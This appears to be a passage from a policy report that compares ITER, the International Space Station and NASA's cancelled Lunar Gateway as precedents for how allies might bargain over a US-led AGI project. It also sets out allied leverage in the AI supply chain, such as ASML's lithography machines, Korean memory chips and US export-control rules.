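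The new dates do not fit the treaty, however. The Agreement runs for 35 years, from 2007 to 2042, and reserves the last five for shutting the machine down unless France agrees to a shorter period. Deuterium-tritium operation would begin two years into that shutdown period. The Council can extend the Agreement by up to ten years, to 2052, but the auditors give 2059 as the new end of the project. The members will probably need an amendment, which all seven must ratify. Each of them, including the United States and Russia, could then demand concessions in return for its consent, whether or not it has paid its share.

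Until the machine runs, the members have no fusion data to share equally, but they do have designs, manufacturing methods and experience with regulators. The ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026) noted that the organization was passing knowledge to private fusion companies, and that French regulators had agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from rules on pressure equipment, a precedent that may help designers of later reactors. Countries with fusion companies ready to use this knowledge benefit more than those without. By Evroux's figures, the United States has 53% of the world's private investment in fusion, China has 34%, and the EU, which pays the most for ITER, has 5%.

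ITER members are also working on fusion machines of their own. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is aiming for net fusion power and electricity by around 2030, and South Korea wants a demonstration reactor by 2035. Fusion projects often run late, so ITER's data could still be the best available in 2039. But if one of these machines works first, the ITER Agreement will not require its owner to share what it learned outside the project, while all seven members will still have access to ITER's own results.

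## Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the two partnerships

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The United States, Canada, Japan and the European governments responded with sanctions, and many of them armed Ukraine. All of them were Russia's partners on the space station, and all except Canada worked with Russia in ITER. Neither project's treaty has a clause for expelling a member. As of December 2026, Russia still belongs to both projects, although several other scientific partnerships with Russia have ended.

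### Thrusters, electricity and seats

When the war began, neither half of the station could work properly alone. Russian engines, on the Zvezda module and on visiting Progress cargo ships, raised the station's orbit when drag from the thin air lowered it, and moved the station away from debris. American gyroscopes held it steady without using fuel, but needed help from Russian thrusters whenever they reached their limit. American solar panels supplied much of the electricity in the Russian modules.

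After the shuttle retired in 2011, only Russia's Soyuz could carry people to the station. SpaceX's Crew Dragon began carrying astronauts there in 2020, so by 2022 Russia could no longer keep American astronauts off the station by refusing them seats.

Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, threatened to exploit the West's remaining dependence on Russia. On the day of the invasion, he publicly asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if the West blocked cooperation. In April he said that normal relations on the station depended on the West lifting sanctions. The sanctions stayed in place, but Roscosmos kept firing the station's engines. It had also brought the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei home on a Soyuz in March, as planned. Rogozin's threat was hard to believe because carrying it out would have endangered Russian crew members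 and deprived Russia of the only place it could send them.

In July 2022 Roscosmos published photographs of cosmonauts on the station holding the flags of the Russian-backed authorities in Luhansk and Donetsk. NASA rebuked Russia for using the station to support its war, but kept working with Roscosmos. Later that month President Putin replaced Rogozin, the head of Roscosmos, and the two agencies agreed to exchange seats, with an American on each Soyuz and a Russian on each Crew Dragon. With this exchange, the station still has crew who can run the American and Russian halves if one type of spacecraft is grounded.

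The arrangement faced an emergency in December 2022, when a docked Soyuz lost its coolant and became risky to use with three people aboard. NASA moved astronaut Frank Rubio's seat liner to an American Crew Dragon so that he could leave in it if the crew had to evacuate. Russia then sent up a replacement Soyuz.

Russia has repeatedly moved its date for leaving the ISS. Rogozin's successor said in July 2022 that Russia would leave "after 2024", and in 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reported that the date is now 2030. It cited a Russian deputy prime minister's office as saying that Russia and the United States have a joint programme to wind down flights late that year.

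The seat exchange will also run to 2030. Roscosmos's current head, Dmitry Bakanov, said in October 2026 that the Americans had asked for the extension (Петрова, 2026, *Роскосмос продлил перекрестные полеты на МКС до 2030 года по просьбе США*). Bakanov has an interest in making Russia look sought after, but his claim is plausible because RT's *NASA намерено продлить соглашение о перекрёстных полётах с «Роскосмосом»* (2026) had reported in August that NASA intended to extend the deal.

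Relations have been worse over the leaks in the Russian part of the station. In June 2026 NASA ordered its astronauts to prepare for evacuation while it disagreed with Russia about how to repair the cracks, according to South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026). The astronauts sheltered in a docked Crew Dragon and soon went back to normal work, Billings reported in *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks* (2026). NASA leads the programme, but the cracked module is Russian, so NASA could protect its crew more easily than it could dictate the repair.

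### ITER's magnet from St Petersburg

Russia is responsible for supplying 25 systems for ITER, some of which would have been hard to replace. According to Science|Business' *Russian participation in ITER nuclear fusion project 'not an easy subject'* (2022), Russia was a major supplier of niobium-tin, the superconducting material in ITER's magnets. It was also making eight gyrotrons, a third of the planned total, which heat the plasma with microwaves.

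Russia's heaviest contribution to ITER was a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across, built by a St Petersburg shipyard. It was supposed to leave in May 2022, but European ports had closed to Russian ships, according to *Despite conflict Russia sends France giant magnet for nuclear fusion* (2022). The magnet left the shipyard on 1 November and reached the site on 10 February 2023, according to ITER's *Russian coil delivered*. Leonid Khimchenko, a scientist working on ITER, said that the tokamak would not work without it. Even so, the late departure probably didn't delay the project, because the magnet goes at the top of the machine and the vessel below it still lacked two of its nine modules in late November 2026.

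EU sanctions explicitly exempted ITER, but this did not solve the shipping problem. In Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022), an official at the agency that manages Europe's contribution predicted a noticeable delay because some Russian shipments were stuck. ITER's spokesman replied that the war had had "remarkably little effect" and that electrical equipment was still arriving overland. The spokesman seems to have been closer to the truth. In October 2024, ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, mentioned difficulties with administration and shipping but none with the work itself, according to SpaceWar's *Fusion project with Russia faces 'rough sea'* (2024). Barabaschi was visiting Russia at the time and had good reason to be polite, but the main known causes of ITER's delays are faulty parts and the pandemic.

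Russia also kept paying. Accounts from ITER (2025) show that it contributed €24.8 million in cash in 2024, slightly more than Japan but well below the American €61.3 million. By the end of that year, the agreed value of the hardware ITER had credited to Russia was about 20% higher than the figure for the United States. These contributions show that the sanctions had not reduced Russia to a member in name only, though they do not prove that it was a more reliable partner than the United States, because members deliver their parts on different schedules.

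Russian engineers still work alongside Europeans at ITER's French site, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. On 3 December 2026, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted the head of Moscow's Kurchatov Institute as saying that Russians would take several posts in ITER's management (*俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位*).

The ITER Council also kept meeting. A few months before the invasion, members had elected a European as its next chair and a Russian, Viktor Ilgisonis, as its next vice-chair, according to Hoist Magazine's *ITER evaluates progress of construction, manufacturing & assembly*. ITER's (2022) press release on the Council's first regular meeting of the war covered the pandemic, a proposed revision of the project plan and the death of the director-general, but did not mention Ukraine. In it, ITER encouraged all members to deliver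 the hardware and cash they had promised. Russia was among the seven members at the June 2026 meeting, according to ITER (2026).

### Whether ITER could have expelled Russia

In March 2022 Jan Panek, a senior European Commission official, told the European Parliament that the ITER Agreement had no provision for excluding a member. The KSE Institute in Kyiv reports that the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, gave the same answer in 2025. The White House announced in June 2022 that it would wind down research ties with Russia, but according to Ambrose, writing for the American Physical Society, it had no authority to do so at ITER.

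Panek thought the rules permitted some lesser sanction, but seven members would have to agree on it, and China and India had not condemned the invasion. He added that the EU could restrict its own dealings with Russian companies without anyone else's approval. The European Parliament later urged something similar in *Discharge 2024*, calling for strict limits on buying Russian components for Europe's share of the work.

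The Ukrainian analyst Lapenko (2026), in *The unpeaceful atom*, argues that political will is the real constraint and that the law is mostly an excuse. The argument has considerable merit. The machine is in France, so European governments could have withdrawn the sanctions exemption and stopped Russian parts at the border, even if Russia kept its vote. But this would have conflicted with Europe's obligations as host and left Europe to replace the parts. The Swedish MEP Teodorescu Måwe (2025), in *Russia’s involvement in ITER*, called Russia's membership deeply problematic but conceded that nobody could exclude one party without endangering the whole project.

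Jørgensen said that Russia's influence was "minimised", according to a Ground News summary (2025). This may be true of day-to-day work, but Russia can still veto decisions that need unanimity. For example, Britain would have needed Russia's consent for the formal link with ITER that it considered in 2023 after leaving the EU's nuclear programme, as Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023) pointed out.

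### Partnerships that ended

ESA had planned to launch its Mars rover, *Rosalind Franklin*, in September 2022. The mission relied on Russia for the rocket, the landing platform and the heating units that would keep the rover warm during the Martian nights. ESA suspended the joint mission in March and ended it in July. It later rescheduled the rover's launch for 2028, with a European lander. Rogozin retaliated by ordering the cosmonauts to stop working with a European robotic arm on the station's Russian segment. He lost his job within days, and an Italian astronaut and a Russian cosmonaut did a spacewalk to work on the arm the following week.

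CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022. Russia was not a member state, but more than 1,100 scientists from Russian institutions took part in CERN's experiments, according to AIP. In June the member states announced they would not renew the cooperation agreement when it expired in 2024, according to Science|Business' *CERN to cut ties with Russia as other research infrastructures mull links* (2022). They let it lapse in November 2024. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow.

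Two research centres in Germany are legally closer to ITER, because Russia was a shareholder in both. The European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, suspended its agreements with Russian institutions. FAIR, an accelerator under construction in Darmstadt, suspended cooperation with Russian state institutions but promised to consult its other partners about the underlying international agreements. *Russia's invasion has upended the politics of Europe's largest research facilities* (Cramer) describes such decisions as quick and made on "shaky legal ground".

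| Project | Russia's position in early 2022 | Main cost of cutting Russia off | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space station | Treaty partner | Control of the orbit of a crewed station | Continues; Russia committed to 2030 |
| ITER | Founding member with a veto | Magnet and heating parts for an unfinished machine | Continues |
| ExoMars rover | Partner in a joint mission | Years of delay | Ended in 2022 |
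| CERN | Observer with an expiring agreement | Loss of researchers and some equipment | Ended in 2024, except for the Dubna-based joint institute |
| XFEL and FAIR | Shareholder | Loss of Russian work and money | Cooperation suspended in 2022 |

Sunk cost does not explain very well which joint projects survived. Europe had already built its rover, but it could store the rover and launch it later, so ending the mission did not waste all that work. Low political visibility does not explain it well either. Few joint projects are more visible than the station, and Russian parliamentarians and ITER representatives attended the magnet's send-off in St Petersburg, according to ITER's *The top ring is on its way* (2022).

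Easy legal exit helps explain why CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, since it only had to wait for its agreements to expire. XFEL and FAIR show that governments could also stop working with a Russian shareholder when they wanted to. But Germany hosted both projects and was by far their largest funder, while the Europeans in ITER had to deal with China and India as equals.

The kind of dependence probably mattered most. Europe depended heavily on Russia for the Mars rover, but that did not save the rover partnership. ESA could put the rover in storage, whereas the station's partners could not shut down a crewed laboratory while they looked for new engines. ESA's other ExoMars spacecraft, an orbiter launched in 2016 with Russian instruments, also kept operating after the rover partnership ended.

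### Dependence, or irrelevance to the war

The ISS and ITER partnerships may have survived because neither made much difference to the fighting. Expelling Russia from ITER would not have hindered the invasion, and Europe would have lost a magnet. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia's partnerships on the Mars rover and CERN's experiments ended even though they were just as remote from the war.

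Lapenko also disputes the premise, arguing that ITER gives Russian institutes experience with superconductors and other technologies that could have military uses, and that some of these institutes also do defence work. Sputnik's article, from the opposite political side, cites reports that ITER's greatest benefit to Russia was a domestic superconductor industry. Russia has benefited, but neither source shows that this has helped its army.

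Mutual dependence better explains why some projects survived and others did not. The treaties' procedures contributed little. NASA responded to the flags with a public rebuke, and two agencies that needed each other negotiated the seat exchange. The treaties helped mainly by omitting an expulsion clause, which would have given ITER's critics a vote to campaign for.

Energy trade shows the limits of this protection. The EU was still buying Russian nuclear fuel in 2025, for €347.9 million by Harici's figures. But European governments have cut or are cutting their purchases of Russian oil and gas because the money was paying for the war, even though they depended on those fuels far more than on any fusion magnet. Dependence therefore seems to protect cooperation best when the cooperation has little effect on the conflict. If partners in an AGI project became adversaries, each could expect the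 other to use the system for intelligence or weapons, so the gas trade would be a closer comparison than ITER.

The two cases are poor evidence about what happens when the lead state breaks its word. Russia was under sanctions but kept delivering its contributions, and the United States did not want to remove it from the station. An ally in a US-led AGI project would mainly worry that Washington might cancel or withhold something it had promised, as it did with the station in 2001. Japan and Europe had much less leverage over the United States in 2001 than Russia had in 2022.

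The station has since become less dependent on Russia. In June 2022 an American Cygnus cargo ship raised its orbit, in a test NASA had planned before the war, and a SpaceX Dragon also raised it in 2024. NASA once expected Russian Progress ships to bring the station down at the end of its life, but has given that job to SpaceX. Russia is also preparing to leave. Bakanov said in October that Russia's planned national station would allow joint projects regardless of the policies of "unfriendly" countries, according to Говорит Москва's *В «Роскосмосе» сообщили о продлении перекрёстных полётов на МКС до 2030 года*.

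## Artemis and the Lunar Gateway, 2019 to 2026: hardware for astronaut seats

Gateway, part of NASA's Artemis programme to return people to the Moon, would have been a small station in lunar orbit where astronauts could stop on their way to the surface. Crews would have visited for short periods, and controllers on Earth would have run it in between. NASA once expected Russia to help build it, as Russia had with the International Space Station, and early plans assigned Russia the airlock. Russia never joined, but Canada, Europe and Japan did, and the United Arab Emirates later took over the airlock.

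NASA promised these partners seats on flights to the Moon in return for hardware. A seat is in some ways better than a percentage share of crew time on the space station. Europe's 8.3% share gave it fewer hours when the crew was small, whereas a seat is either delivered or not, and voters at home can see which. By 2024 NASA had promised nine seats, six of them on flights to Gateway. It dropped Gateway in March 2026 in favour of a base on the Moon's surface.

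### What the partners offered

Canada committed to Gateway in early 2019, before any other partner, as NASA acknowledged when it announced the formal agreement. Canada would supply a robotic arm called Canadarm3 and the fittings it needed on each module, and run the arm from a control centre in Canada. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding concerning Cooperation on the Civil Lunar Gateway* (Canada Treaty Series, 2023), NASA would give Canada one seat on Artemis II, a flight around the Moon without a landing, and one seat to Gateway.

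This was a long commitment for two seats. NASA agreed to consider Canada's robotics work when judging later Canadian offers, but only work done after the first twenty years. Canada did gain prestige from the early seat. The Canadian Space Agency's *A Canadian astronaut will fly to the Moon* (2020) announced that Artemis II would launch in 2023 and make Canada the second country to send an astronaut into deep space.

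ESA signed its own memorandum in late October 2020, according to SpaceQ, which obtained the text through a freedom of information request. ESA would provide a habitation module, a communications system, and a module for refuelling and for viewing the Moon. It would also supply service modules for Orion, the capsule that carries Artemis crews. These sit behind the capsule and provide propulsion, electricity, air and water. ESA had first agreed to build one to cover part of its share of the space station's running costs. NASA promised ESA three flights to Gateway in return for the new hardware.

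Japan made two deals. The first began with a memorandum signed in December 2020, which left the number of astronaut seats to be decided later. The *Implementing Arrangement Concerning Cooperation on the Civil Lunar Gateway*, between NASA and Japan's science ministry (MEXT), then set the number at one. In return, Japan would supply batteries and life-support, cooling and camera equipment, most of it for Europe's habitation module. Japan would also fly four tonnes of cargo to Gateway, with a target date of 2030.

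The second Japanese deal, signed in April 2024, was for a pressurized rover in which two astronauts could live for up to 30 days while crossing the lunar surface. In MEXT and NASA's *Implementing Arrangement Concerning Lunar Surface Exploration Using the Pressurized Rover* (2024), NASA promises two Japanese astronauts a flight to the surface. MEXT (2024) called the arrangement the first the United States had signed with an international partner for a Moon landing. Japan would own the rover, drive it from a Japanese control centre, and supply the spare parts for about ten years. NASA would launch the rover and land it on the Moon.

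The Emirates joined in January 2024, offering the airlock in return for one seat to Gateway. They would have had a weaker position than the other contributors. The Canadian and Japanese memoranda define a "Gateway partner" as a space station partner that signs up, so the Emirates could not be one. The memoranda also require all the Gateway partners to agree before an astronaut from outside the group can visit. An Emirati astronaut would therefore have needed the consent of NASA, Canada, Europe and Japan.

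Neither of the Japanese arrangements puts a price on the hardware or the seats. This made the deals easier to sign, since nobody had to agree on what a trip to the Moon is worth. But it also means that if Japan loses a seat, it has no agreed sum to ask for instead.

### Weaker rights than on the space station

Legally, Gateway was an extension of the space station. The 1998 treaty lets partners add capabilities by separate agreement, and the Gateway memoranda used this provision. They applied most of the treaty to Gateway, including its liability waiver and dispute procedures, but they replaced its main funding rules and left out Article 9, which gives partners use of the station in proportion to what they provide.

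| | Space station | Gateway | Japanese rover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | Treaty, with memoranda under it | Memoranda under the station treaty | Arrangement that creates no rights in international law |
| Use of the facility | Fixed percentages | Plans agreed in a forum that NASA chairs | Plans agreed in a forum with joint chairs |
| Flights for partners' astronauts | Share of the crew, by formula | A number of seats | Two seats |
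| Deadlock on major questions | NASA's chair decides | NASA's chair decides | Either side can take it to the head of NASA and the Japanese minister |
| Notice needed to leave | One year | One year | One year |

Most importantly, the Government of Japan and NASA's *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Cooperation on the Civil Lunar Gateway* sets no percentages for sharing power, crew time and other resources, and puts NASA in charge of them "as a consolidated whole". Japan could propose experiments and ask for crew time, but it had no agreed percentage to cite if it got too little. A fixed weekly allowance would have made little sense because crews would have visited only occasionally, but NASA could still have promised a percentage of crew time on each visit.

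NASA also gained more control over crews. Unlike its counterpart on the space station, the panel that would have assigned astronauts to Gateway had a permanent NASA chair, who could make the decision when members disagreed. A partner could still appeal, and it could refuse to carry out some disputed decisions on its own hardware until the appeal was over. But it could not refuse if that would seriously harm the other partners' use of Gateway, or if the decision concerned safety or day-to-day operations.

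The promises are fairly weak. Each side "shall use reasonable efforts" to do what the memorandum lists, and NASA's list includes the seats. Under the 1998 space station treaty, governments were to use their best efforts to obtain money, while under the Gateway texts they need only use reasonable efforts. That is a looser duty, although the Gateway memoranda state it with "shall", a firmer verb than the "will" in the station's memoranda.

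The Gateway terms are better in one respect. If a party changes its participation in a way that seriously affects the other's ability to do its part, the two must consult, and the party making the change must give "appropriate recognition" to work the other has already done. Europe had no such clause to cite when NASA cut back the space station in 2001. But nobody defined "appropriate recognition", which could range from a new seat to a letter of thanks. The clause also provides for consultation about a change already made, so the partner has little chance to prevent it.

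The rules for leaving favour the United States, as they do on the space station. If Canada ended its memorandum, it would have to hand over whatever NASA needed to continue the programme. If the United States ended it, NASA would have to try to limit the harm to Canada, and those efforts "may include" finding another use for the Canadian hardware under a new agreement. The Government of Japan and NASA agreed to nearly identical terms.

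Canada gave its deal the most formal status. The memorandum is an agreement between the two governments, and Parliament passed the *Civil Lunar Gateway Agreement Implementation Act* (2022) to put it into effect in Canada. It entered into force that December. Japan's rover arrangement has no force in international law. If legal form decided which promises survived, Canada's second seat would be safer than Japan's two seats on the lunar surface.

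### From a proposed cut to a stop-work order

In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed ending Gateway in its budget for fiscal 2026. Congress disagreed, and that July it gave Gateway $2.6 billion in a large tax and spending law. The partners could reasonably have thought then that the project was safe.

Gateway was instead dropped through a change to the Artemis programme. An executive order of December 2025 made it national policy to return Americans to the Moon and keep them there. In February 2026 NASA announced that it was reorganizing Artemis to fly one standard version of its heavy rocket, add a practice mission in Earth orbit, and land astronauts on the Moon in 2028. In March, at an event called Ignition, it presented its plan for a surface base in place of Gateway. In April it ordered Northrop Grumman to stop work on HALO, Gateway's American habitation module.

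The funding clause is therefore a weaker excuse than it was in 2001. The memoranda excuse a party that lacks appropriated funds, but Congress had appropriated money for Gateway. The United States has other defences, since the text allows the list of modules to change and NASA promised only reasonable efforts. Canada could reply that the two governments had "committed to the creation of the Gateway", and that replacing every module with a base on the ground is more than a change to a list. That argument is fair, but Canada could pursue it only through the 1998 treaty's procedures, which cannot force the United States into arbitration.

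The one-year notice period also gives the partners little protection. Even if NASA had ended the memoranda on the day it announced the base, they would have remained in force until March 2027. During that year Canada and Japan would have had valid agreements about a station that NASA had stopped building.

### NASA's case for the change

NASA had good reasons to doubt Gateway. Under the 2020 memoranda, the first crew was to visit in 2024. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) projected that HALO would reach NASA in July 2031 and that Gateway could not operate before 2032, a delay of at least eight years. A subcontractor had found corrosion throughout HALO's main structure. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) identified the subcontractor as Thales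 Alenia Space. European industry therefore worked on the American module too, but under a commercial subcontract that earned Europe no seats.

NASA also wants one crewed landing a year, and argues that it can fly more often if it stops redesigning its rocket. The Moon base plan removes a stop in orbit that a landing does not strictly need. Lori Glaze, a senior NASA official, told the auditors that the rising costs and delays they described supported the decisions NASA announced in March.

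This is a strong argument about Gateway as a project, but a weaker defence of how NASA treated its partners, because NASA was responsible for much of the delay. When NASA signed the main HALO contract in 2021, it aimed to have the module ready for launch in November 2024, although several analyses had put the chance of that at less than 1%. Two years later an independent board put the chance of meeting the revised date, October 2025, at zero. Canada, Europe and Japan were planning their own hardware around the same programme. An ally that builds to the lead state's timetable would do well to ask for that state's internal schedule estimates as well as its official dates.

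The partners may also have lost less than the number of seats suggests. By the auditors' projection, nobody would have visited Gateway before 2032 anyway, and a programme that late might have slipped again. The auditors described their projections as illustrations based on past trends, not full estimates, so the first visit could have come somewhat earlier or later.

### What the $5.9 billion covers

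The inspector general put the combined value of four cancelled or repurposed Artemis contracts at $5.9 billion, up from nearly $2.8 billion originally. The $5.9 billion is the amount written into the contracts, not what NASA had spent, and it excludes anything the partners paid for.

HALO accounted for $1.9 billion, about a third of the total. The other three contracts were for upgrades to the rocket and its launch site. Almost $2 billion was for a more powerful upper stage, and almost $1.6 billion was for a second mobile launch tower. Most of the rest was for an adapter that would have let the rocket carry cargo alongside the crew.

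The rocket upgrades also mattered to the partners. Europe's habitation module was to launch on the upgraded rocket beneath an Orion capsule. After NASA cancelled the upper stage and the adapter, Europe would have needed another way to launch its module even if Gateway had survived. Europe and Japan had faced the same problem when they waited for the space shuttle to launch their laboratories.

NASA has found uses for some of its own Gateway hardware. In August 2026 it announced that Northrop Grumman would turn HALO into three missions to test power, heating and communications equipment on the Moon's surface. The missions will begin during the first phase of the base programme, which runs into 2029. Spaceflight Now noted that neither NASA nor the company had given a cost. Gateway's other main American component, which would have supplied power and propulsion, is to become the core of a deep-space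 test of nuclear-electric propulsion, according to The Executive Brief's *NASA tells Northrop Grumman to stop HALO lunar module work*.

### Where each partner stands in late 2026

| Partner | Contribution | Seats promised | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Robotic arm and its operation | One on Artemis II, one to Gateway | First seat flown; second has lost its destination; future of the arm undecided |
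| Europe | Two modules, communications, Orion service modules | Three to Gateway | Seats have lost their destination; work on the modules continues |
| Japan (Gateway) | Life support, batteries, one cargo flight | One to Gateway | Seat has lost its destination |
| Japan (rover) | Pressurized rover | Two to the surface | Deal does not depend on Gateway; rover launch planned for 2031 |
| United Arab Emirates | Airlock | One to Gateway | Seat and airlock have lost their destination |

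NASA has kept one of the nine promises so far. The Canadian astronaut Jeremy Hansen flew around the Moon on Artemis II in 2026, about three years later than planned. Canada received this seat before delivering Canadarm3, which limited its losses. If both of its seats had depended on Gateway, Canada would have been left with only the arm.

In November 2026, Canada was weighing what to do about its $1.68 billion stake in Gateway and Canadarm3, according to *NASA updates Moon Base CLPS program as Canada weighs Canadarm3's future* (Boucher, 2026). Canada will probably lose less than that, because some of the robotics could be useful elsewhere. But an arm designed to work on the outside of a station has no obvious use at a base on the Moon's surface.

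NASA is also buying from companies much of what the base needs. Boucher reported that in the same month it selected eight firms to bid on landing its cargo on the Moon over the next ten years, and commissioned a nuclear-powered rover. The utility vehicle Canada is planning for the lunar surface is a better candidate for this programme. Canada could offer it in exchange for a replacement seat, but would then be making a second contribution for something NASA had already promised.

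Japan is in the best position of the four. The equipment and cargo flight it was preparing for Gateway have lost their purpose, but NASA's new plan probably makes Japan's rover more valuable, because a surface base needs vehicles. If NASA reaches one landing a year, it will also have more opportunities to fly the two Japanese astronauts.

Those two seats remain uncertain. NASA decides when the astronauts fly, and either side can end the arrangement on a year's notice. NASA had planned to start using the rover on Artemis VII, a mission still several years away. Japan has asked for its astronauts to fly as early as possible, and under the arrangement NASA will take this request into account. Japan would be wise to press for at least one of the flights to take place before it delivers the rover, since Canada in effect secured a flight before delivering its arm.

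The comparison between Canada and Japan suggests that legal form had little to do with what survived. Canada had a binding agreement and a statute, but its second seat no longer has a destination. Japan's rover deal is not binding, but it fits NASA's current plans. The number of cases is small, and a treaty may still help Canada negotiate compensation. Even so, an ally choosing what to contribute should probably worry more about whether the lead state will still want the contribution in ten years than about the agreement's legal form.

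The wording of the promised reward also matters. NASA could not keep a promise of a seat "to the Gateway" after it cancelled Gateway, but it could keep a promise of a seat "on the lunar surface" through many changes of vehicle and route. A right of access to one named AI model or data centre would be as vulnerable to a change of plans as the seat to Gateway.

### Europe's argument about autonomy

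Europe lost more seats than anyone else. It had also relied on the United States for Mars Sample Return, a joint plan to bring Martian rocks to Earth, but the United States cancelled that too. In June 2026 ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, called for Europe to become more independent in space, asking "Do we pilot, or are we merely passengers?" *ESA chief calls for greater European space autonomy* (Jones, 2026) linked the appeal to declining trust in the partnership with the United States.

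Autonomy would be expensive. Europe has had no crewed spacecraft of its own in development since it gave up the Hermes spaceplane in the 1990s, so it would have to develop a capsule before it could send astronauts to the Moon. Governments would also have to fund the work for many years, and ESA's members have disagreed about far smaller commitments. Aschbacher also has an institutional interest in autonomy, because a more independent Europe would need a larger ESA.

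Still, Gateway supports his point. Europe designed its modules for a station that the US could cancel and a rocket that the US could decide not to build. ESA has nevertheless decided to continue with the modules, which keeps the engineers together and gives Europe hardware to offer another project, such as a private station or the Moon base. But ESA risks finishing equipment that nobody needs, as Japan did with its centrifuge.

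A cheaper option is to make better use of the ways the US already depends on its allies. Almost everything the allies offered to Artemis was for Gateway, which NASA could remove and still land on the Moon. Europe's service modules are the main exception. NASA still plans to fly its crews in Orion, which cannot make the trip without a service module. ESA, unlike Canada, therefore contributes something that NASA needs again for every flight.

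ESA could ask for seats on missions to the lunar surface in return for the next set of service modules. Refusing to deliver the modules would also ground the flights its own astronauts hope to take, and would encourage NASA to look for an American replacement. But Russia's regular deliveries to the space station helped it keep a senior place there, and it never had to stop them.

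## Chips, energy and talent as bargaining contributions since 2022

Europe's agreements with NASA specify what Europe receives for its Orion service modules. No comparable agreements cover the allied companies that supply American AI developers. These companies sell machines, chips and materials at market prices, and their home countries gain jobs and tax revenue but no rights in the models that American companies train. Whether these exports could earn allies a share in a US-led AGI project depends on how easily the United States could replace them and whether allies could withhold them.

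### What allies supply

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four firms with equal shares score 2,500. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced chip packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174, while the use of frontier AI models scores about 1,150.

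AI developers therefore have more competitors than some of their suppliers do, which should help the suppliers' governments. But the index counts firms, and American developers are all subject to one government, so an ally negotiating with Washington in effect faces a single seller of American models.

| Input | Allied position | Likely time to replace | Who controls it | Can the supplier withhold it after delivery? |
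| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) makes all EUV machines | Ten years or more | Private firm; Dutch government licenses exports | Partly, through servicing and spare parts |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) makes about 90% of the most advanced processors | Several years | Private firm | No |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) have about 85% | Several years to match the volume | Private firms | No |
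| Materials and tools | Japanese firms are major suppliers of wafers, coatings and equipment | A few years for some materials | Private firms; Japanese government can restrict exports | Partly, because factories use up materials and tools need servicing |
| Sites and power | The EU hosts about 5% of AI computing performance | One to four years | Private operators; host government grants permits | Yes, the host can shut a site down |
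| Researchers | Continental Europe and Britain each employed 8% of top researchers in 2022 | Months or years | The researchers themselves | Rarely |

The replacement times are rough estimates, and advanced AI could shorten them. The figures for Taiwan, European computing and researchers come from *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report by Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025). The memory shares come from Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*.

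ASML's machines are the hardest of these to replace. They print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the laser alone has 457,329 parts. Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build their own EUV machines and failed. ASML could also stop servicing machines it has sold, whereas a finished TSMC chip needs only power to keep working.

South Korea's memory chips are especially valuable during the current shortage. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and that analysts expect the shortage to last well into the 2030s. But the American company Micron supplies the other 15% of high-bandwidth memory. If South Korea stopped selling, the United States would lose most of its supply but would still have a company that knows how to make these chips.

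Japan's Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are major suppliers of silicon wafers, and JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are important makers of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Chip factories have to keep reordering these materials, much as the space station kept needing Russian capsules. But a supplier can lose this leverage by restricting exports. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recounts that Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by building up its own producers.

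Europe has less to offer in energy. Its industrial electricity cost 158% more than America's in 2023, and new data centres wait an average of 48 months for approval. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) suggests Australia, Canada and Norway as hosts. The United States needs help with power, since Rhodium Group expects permits, grid connections and equipment backlogs to limit new supply through 2030. Japan and South Korea could contribute generators and grid equipment even if they hosted no American data centres.

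Researchers would be the hardest contribution for governments to pledge. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure can include people who moved to California years ago and don't want to leave. A government could try to ban its citizens from working on American projects, as Forethought has suggested, but some would probably ignore the ban or change citizenship. Researchers may also matter less in future, because AI agents already do much of the work in leading laboratories.

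### How American export law applies to Dutch machines

Governments normally control exports from their own territory. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US Commerce Department can also require a licence for foreign companies to export goods they make abroad with specified American technology or software. The related de minimis rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of American content. Washington can set that share at zero for particular goods, so that any American content brings them under the rule.

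ASML is exposed to both rules. It develops and builds the light source for its machines in San Diego, according to Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. A machine sent from the Netherlands to Shanghai would never enter the United States, but its American light source could still bring it under American law. If ASML ignored a ban, the United States could cut off parts that ASML needs to build machines for all its other customers.

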